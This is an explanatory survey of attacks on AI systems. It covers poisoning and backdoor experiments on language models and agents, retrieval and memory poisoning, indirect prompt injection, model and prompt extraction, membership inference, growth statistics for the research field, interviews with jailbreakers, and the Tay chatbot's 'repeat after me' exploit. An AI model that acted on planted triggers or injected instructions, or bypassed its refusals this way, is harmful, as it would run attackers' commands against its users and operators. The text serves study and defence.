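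Earlier studies of poisoned language models typically assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean roughly 155,000 poisoned documents of average length. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether an attacker needs that many. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a computing budget.

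The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

A poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

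The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

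A comparison with the averaging example suggests why. In that example, each honest record pulls the mean back, but clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, selected sets of examples. In one fine-tuning test, a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

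Leading models, however, are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The team also did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set at all, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

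### Does the number hold elsewhere?

Public comment sections are one way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many poisoned comments would reach a training set, using saved copies of web pages so as not to tamper with real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

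0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million. But most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 posts, provided the sites accepted them all.

Even then, gibberish might not get through, because some developers have an AI rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish, while about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Slanted content that people seed on the web may survive too, since it reads like ordinary prose.

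More complex behaviour also seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that write commands for a computer to run. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. The trigger was a kind of text that could naturally occur in a user's request. When it appeared, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. On a single try, the largest agent produced the command about half the time.

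A natural trigger also means that the attacker doesn't have to supply the later input, because the victim does. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the largest agent's success rate over 32 tries fell to 10.5%. Using only 250 documents had no effect in any of Hu and colleagues' runs. With 2,500, the best result after all training was 1.4%, though each test with 250 or 2,500 documents was a single run.

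*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls by fine-tuning an agent with 4 billion parameters. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher than 250. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to activate without its trigger, so it was no longer hidden.

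The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over a rival, found the reverse. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and their largest kept under 15%. Perhaps fine-tuning on ordinary conversations corrects a general preference more easily than it removes a response to a trigger that never appears in those conversations. None of these models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

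An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, for other developers to download and build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and extra safety training. Developers can defend against some poisoning by checking where their material comes from. For example, some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its pages. If the publisher supplies a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each original page, the developer can detect the swap. But a matching hash doesn't mean the original was safe. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check commands before they run than to rely on clean data.

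### Poisoned documents and memories

Many applications look up documents before they answer. In the usual setup, called retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the prompt.

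An attacker can influence a model's answer by adding one passage to the collection, if it resembles the question closely enough to rank near the top. If the software retrieves five passages from a collection of 100,000, the poisoned one is 0.001% of the collection but a fifth of the passages the model receives. The passage may contain an instruction, which makes this a form of indirect prompt injection. A plausible false statement, such as a wrong figure in a safety manual, can also work, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

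Competing documents might weaken such an attack, but the evidence is thin. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes attacks on a system that answers questions about building rules. It leaves open whether the results would hold in its larger collections of 70 and 192 documents, which are still tiny by a big company's standards.

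Attackers can similarly corrupt an agent's stored memory. Some agents save notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferred airline or the steps that solved an earlier problem. If an attacker uses a web page to make the agent save a false note, the agent may load that note in later sessions and treat it as reliable, even after the page has disappeared. The attacker needs to succeed only once. The harm may come weeks later in an unrelated task, which makes its source hard to trace unless the software records where each note came from.

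Poisoned documents and memories are easier to remove than poisoned training data. Once someone notices a bad passage or note, the operator can delete it without retraining the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction starts with ordinary queries. For a linear model that returns its exact score,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

the attacker can set every input to 0 and read off *b*. Setting only the first input to 1 gives *w*₁ + *b*, and the attacker can repeat this for each of the others. With 1,000 inputs, 1,001 queries recover the whole model.

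Deep networks are harder to copy exactly, and an attacker can't always determine their parameters from queries alone. If a developer reorders the units in a layer, along with their connections, the list of parameters changes but the outputs stay the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction is impossible. Even finding a different network that always gives the same answers takes, in general, too much computation to be practical.

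Attackers can settle for a copy that usually gives similar answers. They send the target model *f* a set of inputs, collect its outputs, and choose parameters *φ* for a new model *g* that make the average difference between the two models' outputs as small as possible:

minimise over *φ* the average of *L*(*g*(*x*; *φ*), *f*(*x*)),

where *L* measures how much two outputs differ. Developers call this distillation when they use it to train a small model on the answers of a larger one. It is a normal technique, and many companies distil their own models to make them cheaper to run. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model without permission, as some AI companies accuse their rivals of doing on a large scale.

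A copier can collect a lot of material from a language model because its answers are long. If each answer has 500 tokens, 100,000 queries produce 50 million tokens of worked examples. The copy can pick up the target's style, its mistakes, and some of its skill on the kinds of task the queries covered. It does not get the original parameters or training data, and it may do badly on tasks the queries didn't cover. A copier who starts with a capable model needs less from the target, and it is then hard to tell how much of the copy's ability came from the theft.

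Some attackers avoid the official interface. For example, researchers have recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware that ran them. Other attackers try to get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt. This attack, called prompt extraction, can reveal instructions that a company spent months refining, but it doesn't copy the model.

Attackers can also use a copied model as the stand-in for a transfer attack on the original. Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both measures. For example, an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts may look like many separate customers.

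### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can harm someone even if it reveals only that their record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, for example, a person's presence in that set reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest test works because a model tends to make smaller errors on examples it trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses that it was in the training set if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. But some records are easy for any model. A clear photograph of a cat may produce a tiny error even if the model never trained on it.

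Stronger tests correct for this by training "shadow models", some with the record and some without. The attacker then compares the target model's confidence score *s* for the record with the scores from both groups:

Λ = *p*(*s* | record included) / *p*(*s* | record left out).

For example, the scores might follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on 2 for models trained on the record and on 1 for the others. If the target model's score is 2, then Λ is *e*², so that score is about 7.4 times as likely if the model was trained on the record.

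A positive result is also more reliable when members make up a larger share of the candidates. If a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, then among 1,000 of each it flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so about 91% of the flagged records are members.

Now suppose only one candidate in 1,000 is a member. Among a million candidates, the test again flags 100 of the 1,000 members, but it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about 1% of the flagged records are members. For half of them to be members, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

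A membership test can look far more useful in an experiment with equal numbers of members and non-members than it would be to someone checking a whole city's population against the hospital's model. The test could still be dangerous if the attacker already knew that a person had attended the hospital's clinic. Its hit rate at very low false-alarm rates is therefore more informative than its average accuracy.

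### Recovering the data itself

Published statistics can reveal a record nobody meant to release. Suppose a firm reports that its ten employees earn $50,000 on average. After one of them leaves, it reports an average of $48,000 for the remaining nine. The person who left earned 10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000 = $68,000. With enough overlapping statistics, an attacker can solve many such equations together. The US Census Bureau studied this risk in its own data before it changed how it protected the 2020 census.

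A trained model summarises its training data only indirectly, and many attacks recover only part of that data. Model inversion, for instance, can produce an image typical of a class, but the image may not match any real training image. Property inference recovers a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. Researchers have reconstructed actual training examples from some classifiers, but under strong assumptions. One method needed the model's parameters, and another assumed that the attacker already knew every other training record.

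Language models create a more direct risk because they produce the same kind of material they learned from. An attacker can collect many outputs and use a membership test to pick out passages that the model has probably memorised. The base-rate problem also applies here, since most of what a model writes is not a copy of anything. But a long, unusual passage that matches a real document is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a low error score. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a model has to memorise some of its data to reach high accuracy, so preventing memorisation altogether may make models less accurate.

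Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one record. The developer adds carefully measured randomness during training, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way without that record. In its strictest form, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results from the training method *M*,

*P*(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

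Here *ε* measures the possible privacy loss, not the size of a change to an image or the share of poison. Under this rule, a membership test's hit rate can be at most *e*^*ε* times its false-alarm rate. With *ε* = 1 and 1% false alarms, no test can catch more than about 2.7% of members. The 10% test above would be impossible for any *ε* below about 2.3.

Stronger privacy usually makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose a larger *ε*. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, for which *e*^*ε* is more than 300 million. At that value, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the actual protection may be much better than this worst case. To test the actual protection, developers can insert invented records into the training data and measure how easily they can detect those records in the finished model. Differential privacy does not stop model extraction, because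 it protects the records and not the model.

### The attacks by stage, access and objective

Most entries below follow the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues. "Use" means the period after deployment, and the access listed is the minimum an attacker needs for a typical version of each attack.

| Attack | Stage | Access needed | Main objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control of an input | Integrity |
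| Jailbreak | Use | Queries | Misuse enablement |
| Direct prompt injection | Use | Queries | Any of the four classes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Control of content the model reads | Any of the four classes |
| Resource exhaustion | Use | Queries, or control of content the model reads | Availability |
| General poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity |
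| Backdoor | Training, then use | Control of some training data or the parameters, and usually of a later input | Integrity, privacy or misuse enablement |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | Control of the parameters or training code | Availability or integrity |
| Retrieval or memory poisoning | Use | Control of a stored document, or of content an agent may save | Usually integrity |
| Model extraction, including unauthorised distillation | Use | Queries | Privacy of the model |
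| Prompt extraction | Use | Queries | Privacy of the system prompt |
| Membership inference | Use | Queries and a candidate record | Privacy of training data |
| Property inference | Use | Queries or the parameters | Privacy of training data |
| Recovery of training data | Use | Queries, and for some methods the parameters | Privacy of training data |

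## How fast has research on these attacks grown?

### From spam filters to agents

*A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) traces machine learning in computer security to the late 1990s, when it was first used to detect network intrusions and malicious files. Attacks followed quickly, because anyone whose email or program is blocked by a filter has a reason to find out how the filter decides. Spam filters of the early 2000s scored messages by their words, so spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added innocent ones. Researchers began to analyse this contest mathematically in about 2004.

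By the early 2010s, researchers had general methods for evading and poisoning classifiers. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) puts a 2013 paper on evasion, by a group that included Biggio and Roli, first in his reading list for newcomers. At the end of 2013, another group posted experiments in which a deep network labelled a school bus an ostrich. Deep networks were then transforming image recognition, and research on these attacks spread from computer security into computer vision.

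Research on attacks on AI systems began a decade before 2014. Tekeste (2026), in *AML*, a survey of twenty years of attacks and defences, notes that several recent surveys treat 2014 as the field's first year, and calls this a widespread misconception. The mistake matters for measuring growth because a count that begins in 2014 starts near zero and leaves out the earlier work.

Researchers turned to language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, date the start of this work to 2023, when researchers used automated search to find strings of text that defeat a model's safety training. That same year, others showed that attackers could take over applications built on these models by hiding instructions in websites and documents.

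Agents gave researchers in that second line of work much more to attack. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a review of prompt injection, describes how attacks have moved from laboratory demonstrations to working exploits that vendors have confirmed. Two of its examples date from 2025. One flaw let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and another let an attacker run code on a programmer's machine through GitHub Copilot.

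### Carlini's list and its continuation

Carlini also kept a list of papers on adversarial examples from arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their work. He described the list as unfiltered, so it included papers regardless of quality. It had more than 1,000 entries in late November 2019 and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025.

A group at Waseda University in Japan then took over. Its announcement, *New pages*, describes a replacement that updates automatically every week and covers papers posted since Carlini stopped. In the eleven and a half months to 1 September 2026, the group added 2,806 papers, an average of 244 a month. The table gives the monthly average and equivalent yearly total for each period.

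| Period | New entries | Average per month | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 to November 2019 | over 1,000 | about 14 | about 170 |
| November 2019 to mid-September 2025 | about 12,700 | about 182 | about 2,200 |
| Mid-September 2025 to June 2026 | 2,360 | about 248 | about 3,000 |
| July 2026 | 220 | 220 | about 2,600 |
| August 2026 | 226 | 226 | about 2,700 |

The jump after 2019 is too large to be an artefact. Growth since then is harder to measure, because an average over nearly six years doesn't show the trend during that period. Additions were probably well below 182 a month at the start and well above it at the end. If they had risen in a straight line from 80 a month, they would have needed to reach 284 by September 2025 to produce that average. The new list, which continues the old one, has grown at a lower rate than that. Either researchers have begun to post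 fewer of these papers, or the new list is stricter than the old one.

The count is much higher under a wider definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning in general, including those not on arXiv. It found 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, which it puts at 27% of the total. That implies about 33,000 articles worldwide in six years, more than twice as many as were added to Carlini's list in about the same length of time. Both counts include defences as well as attacks.

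### What the classifier lets in and leaves out

Waseda University selects papers with a text classifier trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries. The first step, called TF-IDF, turns each paper into a list of numbers, one per word. A word gets a high number if it occurs often in that paper and rarely in others, so "perturbation" counts for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. The second step, logistic regression, computes a linear score *w*·*x* + *b* from these numbers, as the simplest image classifier does from pixels, and converts it into a probability:

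*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

The list includes every paper with *p* of at least 40%. This threshold is generous, because if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, six in ten of the papers that score exactly 40% do not belong on the list.

On papers held back from training, the classifier scored an AUC of 0.998, which means that given one paper that belongs on the list and one that does not, it ranks the right one higher 99.8% of the time. It could still add many false entries because most papers on arXiv have nothing to do with adversarial examples, the same base-rate problem that weakens membership inference. If it screened 100,000 irrelevant papers in a year and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, it would add 500 false entries.

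Some false entries are obvious from their titles. A paper on training generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, was included with a score of 40%, presumably because of the word "adversarial". A paper on dividing defensive resources in a Lotto game, a problem in game theory, was included with the same score. A study of logic locking, which protects chip designs from copying, scored 55%, and one on overloading web servers scored 53%.

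The relevant papers that the classifier misses may matter more. It learned its vocabulary from Carlini's list, which consisted largely of papers about altered inputs to classifiers. In August 2026 it scored 40 papers at 90% or more and 55 papers from 40% to 49%. Judging by their titles, about nine of the first group and about 30 of the second concern language models, counting models that also take images. A benchmark entirely about prompt injection scored only 41%. If so many relevant papers score just above the cutoff, others like them probably scored just below it and were left out.

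The two lists together hold 16,503 papers, but Carlini chose the papers on one list, and a classifier trained to imitate his choices selected those on the other. The classifier also cannot adapt to changes in the subject as Carlini might have. New kinds of attack bring new words, and the classifier has no weights for words that were not in its training data.

Lorenz (2024), who keeps a parallel list, includes only papers that focus mainly on adversarial examples or use them extensively. He warns that the list may be incomplete because there are so many papers. His short timeline of common attack methods gives a different picture of the field's progress. It names 19 methods, seven of them from 2019 and only four from later years. This is weak evidence, because one person chose the methods and recent ones have had less time to become common. Still, most of the papers on Carlini's list appeared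 after the standard methods did, and many of them presumably apply, refine or defend against those methods.

### Language models, red teaming, tables and robots

At least 80 of the 226 titles that Waseda University lists for August 2026 concern language models or agents. Their topics include poisoned agent memories, malicious add-on "skills" that agents load, and web pages designed to trick an agent into logging in. Fewer than 150 papers concern other topics, compared with an average of 182 a month on Carlini's list between 2019 and 2025. Research on altered images, malware and other classic targets has therefore levelled off or declined slightly, though several papers still appear each day.

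Attacks on language models show a different pattern. Iyer and colleagues took 932 papers from a database kept by the security company Promptfoo and used a Gemini model to extract the attacks each one describes. They kept 863 papers that discuss attacks on a model in use and left out attacks on training.

| Year | Papers on attacks on language models in use | Publications on automated red teaming |
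|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 376 |
| 2023 | 45 | 569 |
| 2024 | 194 | 2,043 |
| 2025 | 365 | 1,352 |
| 2026, first half | 259 | – |

The first column comes from Iyer and colleagues. The number of papers quadrupled in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025. Growth was uneven, with 183 papers in the first half of 2025 and 182 in the second. The 2026 figure is incomplete because the study came out in May. Even if the figure covered all of January to May, it would average 52 papers a month, compared with 30 a month in 2025.

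These numbers are better evidence of a trend than of the literature's size. Promptfoo does not publish formal criteria for what goes into its database, and the August titles on Waseda University's list suggest that the database covers only part of the field. The numbers could also exaggerate the trend if the company collected papers more thoroughly over time.

Of the 863 papers in the collection, 712 discuss jailbreaks, 192 discuss prompt injection, and 49 discuss attacks that disrupt a service. A paper can fall into more than one category. Iyer and colleagues merged duplicate names into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these by target. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the share aimed at getting past safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

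The merging was necessary because researchers often use different names for the same attack. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known automated search for jailbreak strings, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. In all, 6,366 mentions of attacks were merged into those 2,521 distinct attacks, so counting names would inflate the total about two and a half times. The share of mentioned attacks that papers presented as new rose from 14.7% in the second half of 2024 to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. In a manual check, the extraction missed about one attack in ten, mostly obscure ones, so the true share of new attacks may be slightly higher.

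The red-teaming column comes from *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026). The jump in 2024 fits the wave of interest in chatbots. The fall in 2025 does not fit anything else in this section, and it may reflect the date of the search or slow indexing rather than a loss of interest. The search was also broad, so the totals probably include a good deal of ordinary machine learning research. Srivastava and colleagues found that many of the papers it returned referred to standard image datasets, while few mentioned the datasets that red teams use.

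Research on attacks against models that use tabular data has stayed small. Banks, insurers and hospitals rely on these models, which use rows of a table as input, such as a customer's income, debts and past payments. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found only 53 studies that introduce or apply such attacks, and the number published each year levelled off after 2021. Their count is stricter than Carlini's because it leaves out papers mainly about defence, but that cannot explain the size of the gap between the two counts.

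Attacks on tabular data are harder to build than attacks on images. An attacker can set a pixel to any value in its range, but cannot change a date of birth and must keep a total debt equal to the sum of the separate debts. An altered row that breaks such a rule is easy to catch. The gradient methods that work on images do not enforce these rules, so researchers have to adapt the methods to each kind of table.

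Physical systems have attracted more work. Waseda University keeps a second list, which goes back to 2013, of papers on the security of self-driving cars, drones and robots. In the university's main list, at least 15 of the 226 titles for August 2026 concern such machines. Several describe attacks on robots controlled by models that combine vision and language. A printed sign can mislead these models much as a hidden sentence misleads a browsing agent.

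### Did the share rise, or only the total?

Research on attacks can grow quickly and still become a smaller share of AI research if the rest of the field grows faster. MoClaw, a software vendor, counted 17,635 papers in arXiv's three main AI categories in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025, a 6.5-fold increase, or about 31% a year. These totals may count some papers twice because a paper can belong to more than one category.

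At its average rate, Waseda University's list gains about 2,900 papers a year. Divided by the 2025 total, this gives

2,900 / 114,888 ≈ 2.5%.

For comparison, suppose that AI papers grew by a steady 31% a year between MoClaw's two figures. About 360,000 would then have appeared between November 2019 and September 2025, while Carlini's list gained about 12,700:

12,700 / 360,000 ≈ 3.5%.

By these figures, the share of AI research on adversarial examples has fallen by about a quarter. The more recent percentage may be too high, because MoClaw also reports 147,565 papers over a later twelve-month period, and using that total would lower the percentage to 2.0%.

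If the classifier is missing enough papers, the share has not declined. For the share to stay at 3.5% of the 2025 total, about 4,000 papers a year would have to belong on the list, and the classifier would have to be missing more than a quarter of them. That is possible, because many papers on language models only just pass the threshold. The figures therefore do not establish that the share has fallen, but they give no support to the idea that it has risen since 2019.

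National figures also suggest that research on these attacks has grown more slowly than AI research as a whole. Between 2019 and 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, yearly output on adversarial machine learning grew by 105% in China and 23% in the United Kingdom, but fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany. AI papers on arXiv grew by 31% a year, or about 280% over five years. Of the ten countries with the most articles, only India, at 395%, exceeded that rate. This comparison is rougher than the first, because part of arXiv's growth comes from authors who once published only in journals and now post there too.

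Papers on attacks against language models rose nearly fivefold as a share of all AI papers from 2023 to 2025. The count by Iyer and colleagues grew eightfold, while AI papers as a whole grew by about 70%. Much of the rise reflects starting from only 45 papers, but the share still grew by more than 40% from 2024 to 2025.

All these percentages depend on which papers are included in the total. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences over the 25 years to 2024. By MoClaw's count, arXiv received more AI papers than this in 2025 alone. Most arXiv papers never reach a leading conference, and the share of attack research among those that do could be quite different.

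### What drives the growth

Wider deployment best explains the change in what researchers study. Researchers could not study how to hijack an agent's tools until companies released agents with tools, and the share of such attacks tripled as those products spread. It is also easier to publish a flaw in an assistant that millions of people use than one in a laboratory model. But deployment cannot be the whole explanation, because banks and insurers have used tabular models for decades without attracting much research.

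Access to the models probably accounts for much of that difference. A student can test a jailbreak on a commercial chatbot for a few dollars, or download an open-weight model and compute gradients on it for little more than the price of electricity, but cannot query a bank's fraud detector or obtain its customers' records. Saini and colleagues list the scarcity of data from real attacks as a gap in research on intrusion detection, where companies have similar reasons for secrecy. Jailbreaks are the most studied attack on language models. They need only queries, and that ease of access would make them the most studied even if they were no more dangerous than other attacks.

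Competitions give researchers attacks to study, and the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed is one of several. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections, some of them from competitions, into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. In two of the contests, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their aim, but failed attempts are also useful, for example for training a filter. With so many attacks available, anyone can now write a paper on prompt injection without inventing new ones. Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws to a company, probably add less to these counts because they reward private reports and sometimes delay publication.

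Public money pays for some of this research. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, helped fund the review by Saini and colleagues. One grant is too little evidence to judge the total, and there is no sign in the national figures that American funding drove the growth, since American output fell. Company laboratories produce a small share of the articles. The ten companies with the most articles, led by Microsoft with 140, published 836 from 2019 to 2024, or about 2.5% of the world total. Some company research is widely cited, though. Nvidia's 32 articles average 239 citations each.

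Most of the increase came from universities and institutes in China and India. China published more than twice as many articles in 2024 as in 2019, and India nearly five times as many. American articles average 43 citations, Chinese ones 26 and Indian ones 12. Recent articles have had less time to collect citations, which lowers the average most where output has grown fastest, so the gap exaggerates any difference in quality. But the gap still suggests that the number of papers has grown faster than the number that other researchers build on.

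AI help with writing is the hardest driver to assess. Language models can draft text, write experimental code and summarise earlier work, which makes papers easier to produce. If this were the main cause of the growth, output should have risen at about the same rate on every topic. But the number of papers on classic adversarial examples has held steady or declined since 2025, while the number on language models has multiplied. Writing tools may well have raised both counts, along with the total for AI as a whole, but they do not explain why researchers moved from one subject to the other.

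## Who attacks AI systems for curiosity, fun or embarrassment?

Many early jailbreaks came from people who weren't writing research papers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of its answers to requests it was supposed to refuse. Similar posts followed within hours whenever a large company released a new language model. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who did this to learn why.

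### Twenty-eight interviews

The team held the interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The participants included academics, employees of Microsoft and Google, a penetration tester (someone whose job is to break into computer systems with the owner's permission), an artist, and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The team also invited participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

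Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build their categories from what people tell them, rather than giving them a list of motives to tick as a survey would. They attached 265 labels, such as "curiosity" or "responsible disclosure", to more than 2,000 passages in the interview transcripts. They then grouped the labels into 16 categories, chose one central activity, and worked out how the other categories related to it as causes, context, strategies or consequences. They stopped recruiting when new interviews hardly changed the categories. One interviewee joined the team and helped label the transcripts, which gave the team an insider's knowledge but may also have made its account more sympathetic.

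This method is good for discovering motives but doesn't reliably show how common they are. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid numbers, though they define "most" as more than 14 of the 28 people and "many" as 7 to 13.

Most participants attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one replied. Curiosity was also common, and one person described spending an hour or two on trial and error after wondering whether a model would do a particular thing. Several of their games had a fixed goal, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. A typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

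Many participants also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his models under control. Inie and colleagues class this concern, like fun and curiosity, as an "intrinsic" motive, meaning that people pursue the activity for its own sake. That label seems doubtful, because someone who attacks a model to warn the public wants a result beyond the attack. They class professional and social motives as "extrinsic". One participant had ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the post.

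### A community, and what its members leave out

The participants shared ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One estimated that the core group on Twitter was a dozen people at most, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which everyone plays with the same idea. The participants were careful to credit one another. They had no agreed name for what they did and offered at least 25, from "prompt engineering" to "spellcasting".

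Inie and colleagues settled on the term "LLM red teaming" and defined the activity by five features. It is limit-seeking, meaning people try to get a model to do what its creators did not want. It is also non-malicious and done by hand, and people build on one another's work. The fifth feature is what the team calls an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

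"Non-malicious" is the weakest part of the definition. The team recruited people who published their tricks openly, and it acknowledges that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. It also counts open sharing as part of red teaming, so even if the team had found a fraudster who kept a good jailbreak secret, that person would not have counted as a red teamer. The study is strong evidence that a community of playful attackers existed, but not of what share of all attackers they made up. The team also approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

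*Summon a demon and bind it* studied attacks from a time when most chatbots could do little besides produce text, so a thief had little to gain from attacking them. Many of the techniques in the paper no longer worked on the most popular models by the time the journal PLOS ONE published it in January 2025.

### Tay

Groups of strangers were sharing tricks against chatbots long before ChatGPT. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company had built Tay to learn from conversation, and a Microsoft researcher told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*).

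A blog called Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A thread about Tay began at 11:00 in the board's politics section, where users enjoyed provoking people they considered mainstream. For almost six hours they baited Tay more or less at random, which amused them but had little lasting effect. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan with an example.

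This discovery made the attack much easier. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment. The user then switched to the repeating game and got the remark. Others gave a picture of Hitler to a function that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Users of 8chan, a similar board, joined in.

Accounts differ on whether Tay learned the abuse. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay had learned it and begun to produce it unprompted, which would make this a poisoning attack. The blogger at first believed the same, but withdrew the claim later that day after finding no evidence that Tay had reused the inserted phrases. Many of the images in the press came from the trolls, and a screenshot can easily leave out the request that produced the reply.

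Repetition does not explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was "made up". The blogger found another offensive reply, about the comedian Ricky Gervais, that nobody had asked Tay to repeat, and thought that Tay had clumsily combined phrases from its original stock of text. The blogger had no access to Tay's code and admitted that this was guesswork. Still, the timing suggests that most of the worst tweets were repetition, since hours of abuse achieved little and a single command worked at once. If so, the attack on Tay was mainly an integrity attack on a running system, and poisoning played little or no part.

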